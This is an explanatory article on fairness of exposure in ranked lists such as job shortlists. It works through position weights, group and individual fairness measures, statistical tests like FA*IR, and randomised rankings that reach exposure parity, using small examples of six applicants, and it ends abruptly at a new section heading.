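# Fairness of exposure in rankings, and what it leaves unsaid about scores

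## How scores become positions, and positions become attention

Fairness of exposure is a standard for judging ranked lists by whether the members of some group, such as women, get a fair share of readers' attention. When a search engine, an online shop or a hiring system ranks people, products or documents, readers give most of their attention to the first few. The idea comes from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search. It took its present form when Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, and Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, independently proposed treating readers' attention as a scarce resource that a ranking system can allocate badly. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) is a 72-page survey of the methods that followed.

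Behind most ranked lists stands a column of numbers that the reader may never see.

### From scores to an order

Suppose six people apply for the same software job. A model reads the applications and gives them scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. A score is the number a person or a model gives an item before anyone sorts the items. Software then sorts the applicants from the highest score to the lowest. This produces a ranking, which the employer reads from the top, starting with position 1, the best place.

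Scores mean different things in different systems. For Singh and Joachims, a score is a probability of relevance, so 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. In an example from Zehlike and colleagues, an admissions officer adds up a school grade and two test results, each from 1 to 5, and interviews the four applicants with the highest totals, highest first. A language model can judge candidates in several ways. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six on 210 résumés: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a check of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. A model that chooses between two candidates or ranks four need not produce a score.

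Two models' scores may not be comparable even if both use a scale from 0 to 100. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the score cutoff that best reproduced the model's own decisions to shortlist or reject. The cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a score of 60 suggests shortlisting with MiniMax-M3 and rejection with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sorting discards the scale, so the highest scorer takes position 1 whether the lead is one point or fifty.

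In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a current lawsuit over commercial hiring software, two job applicants allege that Eightfold's software scores people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They also allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked applicants and often discard the rest before a human has looked at their applications. The complaint dates from 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The suit rests on consumer-reporting law (the right to see and correct a report about oneself), not on discrimination law. If the allegations are accurate, an applicant's position in the ranking decides whether anyone reads the application.

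### From an order to attention

Position bias is the tendency of readers to look mostly at the top of a list, whatever is there. Biega and colleagues cite research on web search in which the top documents got most of the clicks, often regardless of their relevance. The effect also appears in rankings of people. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) studied a page that suggests people to connect with, and found that moving a person up one rank raised the probability of an invitation by 3.8% to 6.3%. An ordinary regression on the same 3.9 million observations put the effect at only 0.5%. The larger estimates use random assignment of viewers, which helps separate the effect of the position from the appeal of the person in it.

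To calculate with position bias, researchers give each place in the list a position weight, the share of attention they assume it gets. The usual choice is

weight of position j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

which gives 1 for the first position, 0.631 for the second and 0.5 for the third, and falls to 0.356 by the sixth. The formula comes from discounted cumulative gain, a common measure of search quality that counts a good result for less the further down it stands. It is a convention more than a finding. Zehlike and colleagues note that the base of the logarithm is an empirical choice, and *What's in a Query* (2025) introduces the logarithmic curve openly as an assumption. The base matters less than one might expect, because a change of base multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ratios alone. The shape matters a good deal more. An employer who reads three applications and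 stops gives the fourth applicant nothing, where the formula assumes 0.431. Singh and Joachims define the weight as the fraction of users who examine a position, and they suggest putting in measured values where someone has them.

Exposure is the attention an item can expect to get, given the weights of the positions it holds. In a fixed order, an applicant's exposure is simply the weight of his or her position. But a fixed order has no way to treat two equally good applicants equally, since only one of them can come first. A system can get round this by varying the order, so that different employers see different lists. Exposure then becomes an average over the positions an applicant might hold:

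exposure of applicant i = Σⱼ P(i, j) × v(j)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that applicant i holds position j, v(j) is the weight of that position, and the sum runs over all positions. If a coin toss decides which of two applicants comes first and which comes second, each has an exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.631, or about 0.815. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list again.

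Each applicant's probabilities add up to 1 because the applicant has to be somewhere in the list, and each position's add up to 1 because exactly one applicant fills it. The total exposure in a list of six is therefore always 3.305, however the system orders or shuffles it, so more exposure for one applicant leaves less for the others.

### The probability ranking principle

Sorting applicants by score follows the probability ranking principle, under which a retrieval system should list documents in order of their probability of being relevant or useful. Robertson (1977) examined this principle in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*. According to *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023), ranking this way is by far the most common approach.

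Sorting by score maximises a list's usefulness to its reader, if usefulness is the sum, over all positions, of the position's weight times the score of the candidate there. If a lower score sits directly above a higher one, swapping the two candidates raises usefulness by the difference between the two weights times the difference between the two scores. Both differences are positive, so the swap always helps, and when no helpful swap remains the list is in order of score. This argument works for any weights that fall from top to bottom. A second justification doesn't need weights. If the reader goes down the list and stops at an unknown point, sorting by probability of relevance maximises the expected number of relevant candidates seen by then, wherever the reader stops.

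Robertson showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. Its main weakness is that it treats each document's value as independent of the others. If the first five applicants all have the same speciality, a sixth with a different one may be worth more to the employer than their score suggests.

The more serious objection for fairness is that gaps in attention can be much larger than gaps in score. Sorting uses only the order of the scores, and the position weights then determine how much attention each person gets. In the list of six applicants above, the last applicant scores 6% lower than the first but gets 64% less attention. Even the runner-up, whose score is only 0.01 lower than the first, gets 37% less. Biega and colleagues describe the same mechanism in a list where all the scores are nearly equal. Tiny differences in score put people in distant positions, and if the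 system shows the same ranking to every searcher, the same people lose out each time. Singh and Joachims ask whether such a winner-take-all allocation is fair when the winner has only a tiny advantage.

The exact order matters very little to the reader. By the sum above, the sorted list has a usefulness of 2.647. Reversing the list, so that the lowest score comes first, lowers this to 2.607, a loss of about 1.5%, but it nearly triples the exposure of the applicant who moves from last place to first.

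*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) grants that the principle serves the reader well when the estimates are unbiased and certain, but argues that it treats people unfairly when the model is unsure about their merit, meaning whatever they deserve attention for. A lead of 0.01 may well be noise, but it looks the same as any other lead once the software has sorted the list.

### Fair to whom

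The principle serves only the reader. Singh and Joachims think a ranking system also has responsibilities to the items it ranks, and that the balance depends on what those items are. Someone looking for a library book has a strong claim to the most useful order, and the books have hardly any claim against it. Job applicants have a stronger claim than books do. Singh and Joachims look for the most useful ranking that meets a chosen fairness constraint, such as equal average exposure for two groups. Biega and colleagues instead minimise unfairness while keeping the loss of ranking quality within a set limit. Either approach may make the ranking less useful to the reader, though the loss would be very small for six nearly equal applicants.

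*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of fairness to the people on the list. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly, while group fairness requires it to treat whole groups similarly. Group fairness needs a protected group, the group whose treatment someone wants to check. Members of this group usually share a trait that discrimination law covers, such as sex, race, age or disability, and everyone else forms the non-protected group. Researchers often use the term more loosely. For example, Singh and Joachims also apply their method to news articles, grouped by source.

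Suppose the first three of the six applicants are men and the last three are women. Group fairness depends on how much attention the women get compared with the men. Individual fairness depends on whether applicants with nearly equal scores get nearly equal attention, regardless of sex. Here they don't, and the men have grounds for complaint too, because the third man scores 0.80 to the first man's 0.82 but gets half as much attention.

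Biega and colleagues point out that individual fairness, which they define as attention in proportion to relevance, implies group fairness, because the proportion still holds when attention and relevance are summed over a group. Group fairness does not guarantee individual fairness. In a list with three women, one in first place can raise the average for women while the other two stay at the bottom. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured how much group and individual fairness can differ, though for the users who receive recommendations and not for the items on a list. They had language models recommend films, job titles and music artists, and computed the Gini index of recommendation quality, where 0 means that everyone is served equally well. For one model's film recommendations, the index was 0.130 between twelve groups of users and 0.705 between individual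 users. Averaging within the groups had hidden most of the inequality. It can do the same when people are the items being ranked, so a good result for groups of job applicants would deserve the same caution.

### Three lists of six applicants

The measures of fair exposure are easiest to follow on small lists. Each of the three lists below has three men and three women, in order of score.

| Position | Position weight | Close list | Wide list | Alternating list |
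|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | man, 0.82 | man, 0.82 | man, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.631 | man, 0.81 | man, 0.81 | woman, 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | man, 0.80 | man, 0.80 | man, 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.431 | woman, 0.79 | woman, 0.03 | woman, 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.387 | woman, 0.78 | woman, 0.02 | man, 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.356 | woman, 0.77 | woman, 0.01 | woman, 0.40 |

The close list and the wide list adapt an example from Singh and Joachims. Their paper gives the example's scores as 0.81 to 0.76, but the results it reports follow from scores of 0.82 to 0.77.

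The men and women stand in the same order in the close list and the wide list, so each applicant has the same exposure in both. If the scores are probabilities of relevance, however, 79% of employers would find the woman in fourth place relevant in the close list, compared with 3% in the wide list. Reversing the order makes the close list about 1.5% less useful to the reader and the wide list about 44% less useful. Someone who sees only the order and each applicant's sex can't tell which of the two lists they are looking at. The alternating list spreads the women through the order, and there too each woman scores 0.10 below the man directly above her.

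The order also doesn't show where the scores came from. Singh and Joachims say in a footnote that the men's small lead in their example might come from 3% of the employers being biased, but that they don't address this problem. Their method takes the scores as given and addresses only how to share out the positions. Even if a system shares them out fairly, by whichever definition, we can't infer from that whether the scores are fair.

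## Fair shares of the top positions

The simplest way to check a ranked list for fairness is to count how many people from each group are near the top. If half the applicants are women, an auditor can compare the number of women in the first ten places with five. This takes only the order and each applicant's group. A measure that ignores the scores in this way is a position-only measure, and it must give the close list and the wide list the same result.

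### Counting at several cut-offs

One count isn't enough. In a list of 20 with ten women, five women in places 6 to 10 make the top ten look balanced, but an employer who stops after five applications reads only men's. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, therefore count at a series of cut-offs (the top 10, the top 20 and so on) and give the early ones more weight. They call one of their measures normalized discounted difference, or rND. With women as the protected group, it is

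rND = (1/Z) × Σᵢ (1/log₂ i) × | women's share of the top i − women's share of the whole list |

where i runs over the cut-offs. The factor 1/log₂ i is the discount. It is 0.301 for the top 10 and 0.151 for the top 100, so an imbalance in the top 10 counts twice as much as an equal one in the top 100. The normaliser Z is the highest value the sum can reach for a list of that length with that many women. Dividing by it puts the result between 0, the best value, and 1, the worst.

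Six applicants are too few for a cut-off at 10, but the top 2, top 4 and top 6 will do.

| Cut-off | Discount | Women's share, close list | Gap from 0.5 | Women's share, alternating list | Gap from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.387 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the close list the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. No order of three men and three women gives a larger sum, so Z is also 0.625 and rND is 1. The wide list scores 1 as well. The alternating list scores 0, a perfect result, although a man ranks above a woman in every successive pair. This is because the cut-offs fall just after each woman, and moving them to 3, 5 and 6 raises the score to 0.41.

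*Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) defines rND with a cut-off at every position and the weights 1/log₂(1 + i), and divides by the sum of the weights instead of the worst case. Under this definition, the close list scores 0.37 and the alternating list 0.19. An rND value therefore means little unless its author also gives the cut-offs and the normaliser.

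Yang and Stoyanovich's second measure, rKL, keeps the discount and the normaliser but replaces the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

rKL = (1/Z) × Σᵢ (1/log₂ i) × Σ_g P(g) log( P(g) / Q(g) )

P(g) is group g's share of the top i, and Q(g) is its share of the whole list. The inner sum can run over any number of groups, so rKL also works for several racial groups or age bands. It is also smoother than rND, which helps when a system has to learn to rank fairly. However, the divergence shrinks faster than the gap. In the close list, the gap in the top four is half the gap in the top two, while the divergence is less than a fifth as large.

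Their third measure, rRD, compares ratios of women to men instead of shares:

rRD = (1/Z) × Σᵢ (1/log₂ i) × | women in top i / men in top i − women in list / men in list |

Yang and Stoyanovich set a fraction to 0 if either number in it is 0, so a top two of two women counts the same as a top two of two men. Ratios are also lopsided, since three women to one man is 3 but one woman to three men is only 0.33. With cut-offs at 2, 4 and 6, the sum is 1.33 for the close list and 2 for its mirror image, which puts all the women first. If Z is the highest sum any order can reach, the worst list for women gets 0.67 and the best gets 1. They conclude that rRD only makes sense when the protected group is at most half of the list and the ranking doesn't favour it.

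### Three readings of the same defendants

Yang and Stoyanovich tried the measures on nearly 7,000 records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that several American jurisdictions use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had analysed the same records for racial bias in the scores.

| Ranking and protected group | rND | rKL | rRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism score, by race (black defendants, 51%) | 0.44 | 0.17 | not applicable |
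| Prior arrests, by race | 0.23 | 0.04 | not applicable |
| Recidivism score, by sex (women, 19%) | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.20 |

All the measures run from 0 to 1, but their values are not directly comparable. The ranking by prior arrests is noticeably unbalanced by rND but nearly fine by rKL. Much of this difference arises because, for moderate gaps, the divergence used in rKL grows roughly with the square of the gap. Squaring the three rND values gives 0.19, 0.05 and 0.02, close to the rKL values. A threshold such as "below 0.1 is acceptable" would therefore be far more lenient with rKL than with rND.

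The 0.44 also doesn't show which group ranked nearer the top, because rND ignores the direction of each gap. Nor does it show whether a high position is good or bad for the people ranked there. It is bad in a list that puts the highest risk of reoffending first.

### Allowing for chance

Random orders can look unfair too. Three men and three women can be ranked in 20 different orders by sex. With cut-offs at 2, 4 and 6, four of those orders get an rND of 1, the worst possible score, so a lottery would produce that score one time in five.

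Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, deal with this by turning the count into a statistical test. The user chooses a minimum share p for the protected group and a significance level α, the accepted risk of rejecting a fair list. The test then compares the list with one in which a biased coin decides, place by place, whether the next person comes from the protected group (with probability p) or not. For the first k places, with x protected people among them, it computes the probability that the coin would give x or fewer:

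F(x; k, p) = Σⱼ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to x

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. The first k places pass if F is greater than α. The whole list passes only if every prefix passes (the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on).

For a given p and α, software can work out in advance how many protected people each prefix needs, so nobody has to compute F for each new list. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a list needs at least one woman by position 4, two by position 7, three by position 9 and four by position 12. The close list has no woman in its top three, which a fair coin would produce with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. That is above 0.1, so the top three pass. A woman holds fourth place, as required, and the rest of the list passes too.

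Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with searches on XING, a career website used mostly in German-speaking countries. The top ten for "economist" had one woman, in first place, and the top ten for "copywriter" had one, in seventh. At a minimum share of 40%, a list needs one woman in the first five places and two in the first nine, so both lists fail. For "market research analyst", men were the minority, with two in the top ten. That list passes at 40% but fails at 50%.

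Each test of a prefix can reject a fair list by chance, so a fair list of 100 that must pass 100 tests will fail at least one of them more than 10% of the time. The usual corrections assume that the tests are independent, but the top 11 contains the top 10, so they would be too strict. Zehlike and colleagues compute the risk directly. They cut the list into blocks at the points where the required number rises, then go through the blocks in order, tracking the probability that a list generated by coin tosses has met every requirement so far. The probability after the last block is the chance that a fair list passes. They then search for the level per test that brings the overall risk of rejecting a fair list to α. For p = 0.5 and an overall level of 0.1, the level per test drops to 0.0207 for a list of 100 and to 0.0096 for a list of 1,000.

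Oddly, the test becomes more lenient at the top as the list gets longer. At a significance level of 0.0207, the first woman can appear as late as position 6, rather than position 4. The extra tests further down don't help an employer who reads only five applications.

If a list fails, the FA\*IR algorithm can repair it. It sorts the protected and non-protected candidates into two queues by score and fills the list from the top. Where the table of minimum counts requires a protected candidate, it takes the highest-scoring one left. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from either queue. Candidates from the same group therefore stay in order of score, and the algorithm places someone above a higher scorer only when the table requires it.

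In one experiment, Zehlike and colleagues ranked about 18,000 people by how unlikely COMPAS judged them to reoffend, as if to select 1,000 for a pardon or a reduced sentence. Black defendants made up 51% of the pool but 25% of the top 1,000. With a minimum share of 50%, the algorithm raised their share of the top 1,000 to 46%. It didn't reach 50% because its statistical test allows any shortfall that chance could plausibly explain. The list lost about 1.4% of its quality, measured by discounted cumulative gain, but one person in it dropped 319 places.

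### Drawing from a finite pool

The coin gives the same chance of a woman at every place, whereas the chance in a real pool changes as applicants are placed. After three men have taken the first three places in the close list, only women are left, so the chance that the next applicant is a woman is 1, but the coin still puts it at 0.5. Zehlike and colleagues assume at least k candidates of each kind for a list of length k. This ensures that neither kind runs out before the list is full, but the coin's odds still don't reflect who has already left the pool.

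*hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with draws from the actual pool. If protected people hold y of the first j places, the chance that the next person is protected is the share of protected people among those left, (nₚ − y)/(n − j), where n is the size of the pool and nₚ is the number of protected people in it. This is the same as shuffling the applicants. The number of protected people in the top k then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which varies less than the binomial, so the test is stricter.

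At the 10% level, the close list passes the binomial test but fails the hypergeometric one. The chance of no woman in the top three is 0.125 with the coin and 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 with a shuffle, and the tests in both papers reject a list when this probability is at or below the chosen level.

Correcting for repeated testing doesn't solve the problem. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues generate many random shuffles (about 1.5 million for an error margin of 0.001), record the least likely prefix in each, and score the observed list by the share of shuffles that are at least as extreme. Only one of the 20 possible orders is as extreme as the close list, so the close list's score is 0.05. With binomial tests, the correction lowers the significance level of each test, which can only make passing easier.

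At the uncorrected 10% level, the hypergeometric test requires one woman in the top three. Both lists fail, and the repair in each is to swap the man in third place with the highest-scoring woman, who is fourth. In the close list, he scored 0.01 more than she did, and the swap makes the list about 0.03% less useful to the reader. In the wide list, he scored 0.80 and she scored 0.03, and the loss is about 3%.

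The choice of test matters most when a list includes more than about 10% of the pool or when the protected group is small. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric test for a shortlist of 30 from 50 applicants. The binomial test is good enough for the first ten results of a web search, where the pool is enormous or unknown.

Everyone outside the top k is below it, so a two-sided hypergeometric test of the top k also tests the rest of the list. In a cohort of university students ranked by grades, all the women were in roughly the first 70% of the list, which left only men at the bottom. The hypergeometric test flagged this, with a score of 1.68%, but the binomial test did not. In another cohort, of 56 students, both tests found that students from poorer families ranked too low.

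The students were ranked by grade, so the result for the poorer students shows that grades were correlated with family background in that cohort. It can't show whether the grading was unfair or the poorer students had arrived less well prepared. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues assume that group membership should not influence position, and they leave a version that uses the underlying scores to future work.

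### Which share is fair

Every measure so far needs a target, and the target can matter more than the choice of measure. If a pool of 100 engineers includes 20 women, a top ten with two women is exactly proportional to the pool. The same top ten fails the binomial test if the target is a population that is half female, because random selection at that rate would put two or fewer women in the top ten only 5.5% of the time. If the target is a legal minimum of 40%, that probability rises to 16.7% and the top ten passes.

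rND, rKL and rRD use the pool, and so does the basic hypergeometric test. The pool is a natural benchmark if the only worry is what the ranking system does to the people who applied. It is a poor one if women stayed away because they expected to lose, since a proportional ranking then passes their absence on.

FA\*IR lets the user choose the target proportion, p. Zehlike and colleagues mention two official targets as of 2017: a goal that 12% of workers in US federal agencies be people with disabilities, and a Spanish rule that women must be at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts. They add that such rules don't require perfect parity, because qualifications may differ between groups for legitimate reasons. The test has little power over short lists when the target is low. With p = 0.12 and α = 0.1, a list can pass with no disabled applicants in its first 18 positions.

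A fixed quota can work against the group it protects. With the quota set at 40%, two women in the top ten are enough to pass, even if women are 60% of the pool and a proportional list would have six. If the target is above the group's share of the pool, the list runs out of protected candidates early. For example, if 30 of 100 candidates are protected and the target is 50%, a list that keeps to the target uses all 30 by about position 60, and everyone below comes from the other group. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues propose a softer version that gives each protected candidate extra weight in the draw, 2.33 in this example. The chance of drawing a protected candidate then starts at 50%, and the group's share moves back towards 30% further down the list.

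Employers may also have several targets at once. *Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2021) extends the FA\*IR test to several protected groups, but this requires more computation. Another approach, described in the survey by Zehlike and colleagues, sets a minimum and maximum number of people from each group in each prefix of the ranking, then looks for the most useful list within those limits. When the groups overlap, as sex and race do, even determining whether such a list exists can be computationally intractable. In the survey's example, requiring a top four to include at least two people of each sex and one of each of three races lowers its total score from 68 to 53.

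These choices reflect a view about the scores. The survey classes rND and similar measures as measures for people who believe the scores are already biased against the protected group, so a fair process would have produced similar results for both groups. Someone who trusts the scores has no reason to expect proportional counts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes a position between these two, with an audit that checks whether a ranking still depends on group after controlling for attributes relevant to the task. The auditor then has to decide which attributes are legitimate and needs data on them, which a simple count does not require.

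### When the group labels are guesses

A count of each group's members in the top positions is only as accurate as the group labels. Many organisations don't know their applicants' race or sex, and sometimes the law stops them from asking. US credit law, for example, stops lenders from asking about race. Organisations may guess instead. American lenders and health insurers use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which infers race from surnames and addresses.

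Ghazimatin and colleagues give an example with four job applicants, ranked Bob, Charles, Alicia, Clair, with both men above both women. If a model labels Bob and Alicia correctly but labels Charles a woman and Clair a man, the list appears to run man, woman, woman, man. With cut-offs at 2 and 4, rND falls from 1 to 0, so a completely segregated list scores as perfectly mixed.

They also prove that no formula can repair this in general. For example, scores might be spread evenly between 0 and 2, with a model guessing that everyone above 1 is a woman and everyone below is a man. In one world, sex is unrelated to the scores. In another, the guesses are always right. An auditor sees the same scores and guesses in both worlds, but the ranking is perfectly fair in the first and as unfair as possible in the second.

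Progress therefore depends on an assumption about the errors. If they have nothing to do with the scores once we know a person's true group, wrong guesses shrink every gap by the same factor, and

true rND = rND from guessed labels / (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of men labelled as women and b the share of women labelled as men. In one test, a model that guessed authors' sex from their first names mislabelled 9% of the men and 12% of the women, so the guesses would show about 79% of the true imbalance. A model that guessed from surnames whether footballers were English or German had error rates of 16% and 33%, and would show only about half. In the example with Bob and Charles both rates are 50%, the divisor is 0, and nothing can recover the true value.

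If the scores depend on the guessed trait rather than the true one, guesses exaggerate the imbalance and the correction has to go the other way. An auditor needs the true labels to find out which case applies, but they are usually missing.

Even an accurate model can produce misleading estimates if its mistakes fall mostly on one group. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, add that error rates measured on a whole database may not hold for the people a particular search brings up. They run the same search on a separate set of people whose groups are known, measure the errors there, and use them to correct the estimated shares. The method also works for more than two groups, and it beat earlier methods in their experiments on a public collection for fair-ranking research. It still needs some people to disclose their group.

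Guessed group labels do more damage when a system uses them to re-rank people. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) ran a re-ranking algorithm developed at LinkedIn on 3,251 chess players with guessed labels. The algorithm gives each labelled group at least its proportional number of places, rounded down, however many places are counted from the top. One name-based model labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as white. The algorithm then gave places meant for Hispanic men to other people, and Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share of the top places than in the original list. With that model's labels, the re-ranked list was less fair overall than the original.

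Ghosh and colleagues advise against re-ranking with inferred labels unless the inferences are extremely accurate. The alternative is to ask people which group they belong to. If people are reluctant to answer, or someone could misuse the data, Ghosh and colleagues think developers should seriously consider whether to rank people by algorithm at all.

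## Equal exposure for groups

Position weights let an auditor compare groups without choosing any cut-offs. The auditor adds up the weights of the places women hold and compares the total with that for men.

### Difference, ratio and share

Singh and Joachims compare averages, so that a group doesn't look favoured just because it is large:

average exposure of a group = sum of its members' exposures / number of members

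Parity holds when both groups have the same average exposure. In the close list, the men average (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.710 and the women average (0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356) / 3 = 0.391.

| | Close list | Alternating list |
|---|---|---|
| Men's average exposure | 0.710 | 0.629 |
| Women's average exposure | 0.391 | 0.473 |
| Difference | 0.319 | 0.156 |
| Ratio, women to men | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Women's share of all exposure | 35.5% | 42.9% |

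The wide list has the same values as the close list.

A ratio of 0.55 means that the women get 45% less exposure than the men. Singh and Joachims report 30% less in the text of their paper, for the same order and weights. The base of the logarithm can't explain the discrepancy, because it cancels out of the ratio. The 30% may be the difference between the two groups' average exposures, 0.32, read as a percentage.

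The difference does depend on the base. With natural logarithms it rises from 0.319 to 0.460. The ratio is not symmetric around 1. If the women hold the top three places it is 1.82, which is further from 1 than 0.55 is. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, use the logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.60 for one list and +0.60 for the other. They also warn that ratios grow towards infinity when the group in the denominator gets almost no exposure.

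Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, compare a group's share of all exposure with a target share. Raj and Ekstrand named this approach attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF. If the target for the women is 50%, the close list leaves them 14.5 percentage points short. When the target is the group's share of the list, meeting it means that every group has the same average exposure. Other targets are possible, such as the group's share of the population. The method works for more than two groups, and for people whose group is uncertain, who can count as, say, 70% female. Raj and Ekstrand judged it the most generally useful measure for a single ranking.

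The *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) describes a shared test for search researchers. The target share of exposure for each group is halfway between its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the actual and target shares, so a perfect match scores 1. The organisers multiply this score by a measure of search quality to get a final mark. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses the same formulas to compare language models that re-rank search results with and without reasoning.

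With a target of 50% and base-2 logarithms, the close list scores 0.984, the lowest possible score for any order of three men and three women. A list with every woman at the bottom therefore looks nearly perfect, and fairness would hardly affect the final mark for such a short list.

### How to reach parity

No fixed order of three men and three women gives both groups the same average exposure. The closest is man, woman, woman, woman, man, man, or the same order with men and women swapped. In the first order, the women average 0.521 and the men 0.581, a ratio of 0.90.

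Singh and Joachims therefore choose randomly among several orders. Working out a probability for every possible order would be impractical, since six applicants have 720 orders and 20 applicants have more than two quintillion. But exposure and usefulness depend only on P(i, j), the probability that applicant i is in position j, and six applicants have just 36 of these. In a table with a row for each applicant and a column for each position, these probabilities form a doubly stochastic matrix, which means every row and column adds up to 1.

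The task is to find the 36 probabilities that maximise

usefulness = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ × P(i, j) × v(j)

where uᵢ is applicant i's score and v(j) is the weight of position j. The rows and columns must still add up to 1, and parity adds one more condition:

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ × P(i, j) × v(j) = 0

Here fᵢ is 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman, so the left side is the men's average exposure minus the women's. None of these formulas multiplies one unknown by another, so the task is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

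Parity always has a solution, because a complete shuffle gives everyone the same exposure. Other fairness conditions sometimes have no solution. Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues used a condition that ties exposure to merit in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking* (2021), and their software found no solution for 47% of the searches in one collection and 46% in another. They kept the original ranking for those searches.

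For the close list, the parity condition works like a bonus on the women's scores. A bonus of 0.03 lifts 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 to 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, so each woman ties with one of the men. Chance can then break the ties. One of the best solutions is:

| Applicant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
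| Man, 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman, 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The system has to draw a complete order, because drawing each place separately from this table could put the same woman both first and second. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition supplies complete orders by splitting any doubly stochastic matrix into a weighted mix of them. The software picks an order that uses only non-zero entries, takes the smallest of those entries as the order's probability, subtracts that amount from each entry the order uses, and repeats until nothing is left. For six applicants, 26 orders are always enough.

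Two rankings are enough here. One puts a man first in every pair, and the other puts a woman first. The system picks one at random, each with probability 0.5, and shows it to the employer.

In this case, parity lowers the ranking's usefulness to the employer by only 0.4%, from 2.647 to 2.636. Singh and Joachims report a fall from 3.8193 to 3.8031, which is the same loss calculated with natural logarithms. For the wide list, the same coin toss would lower usefulness by 21%.

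Longer lists need less randomness to give groups equal exposure. Singh and Joachims also ranked 25 news articles from two sources, and the most useful ranking that gave both sources equal exposure was almost a single fixed order, with some randomness near the top.

Developers can also train a ranking model to produce randomised rankings. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, use a model that fills the list from the top. A document's chance of taking the next place grows exponentially with its score. They sample rankings from the model, estimate each document's exposure, and adjust the model to improve the developer's chosen function of exposure, which can be a measure of fairness.

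### Fair on average

The coin toss is fair "in expectation", meaning on average over many draws. Neither order has parity by itself, since the women's exposure is 0.75 times the men's in one and 1.33 times in the other.

The best-placed woman comes first or second, so her exposure averages 0.815. If 100 employers run the search with independent draws, her average will almost certainly be within 0.05 of that. If she applies for one job with one employer, she gets only one draw. If that draw puts her second, the employer will see the same order on searching again when the system ties the draw to the employer's identity, as Singh and Joachims recommend. She has had a fair chance, as in a lottery. That may be enough for a news article that thousands of readers see, but it is much less comfort to someone who needs a particular job.

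The choice of orders can reduce the role of luck. Suppose the coin flip is between man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the same order with men and women swapped. The table of probabilities and the usefulness stay the same, but the ratio in any one list is now 0.85 or 1.18. Both mixes are equally good solutions to the linear program, so a developer who cares about single lists has to choose the better one separately.

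Neither mix closes the gaps among the women themselves. The third has an exposure of 0.372, less than half that of the first.

An auditor can learn little from a single list if the system randomises its rankings. Sapiezynski and colleagues sent the same query to a dating service every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles each. They tested whether black users got attention in proportion to their numbers. The more lists they combined, the more often the combined results passed the test. They needed to combine more lists to get a pass when they assumed that readers pay most attention to the top of each list.

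### Other assumptions about attention

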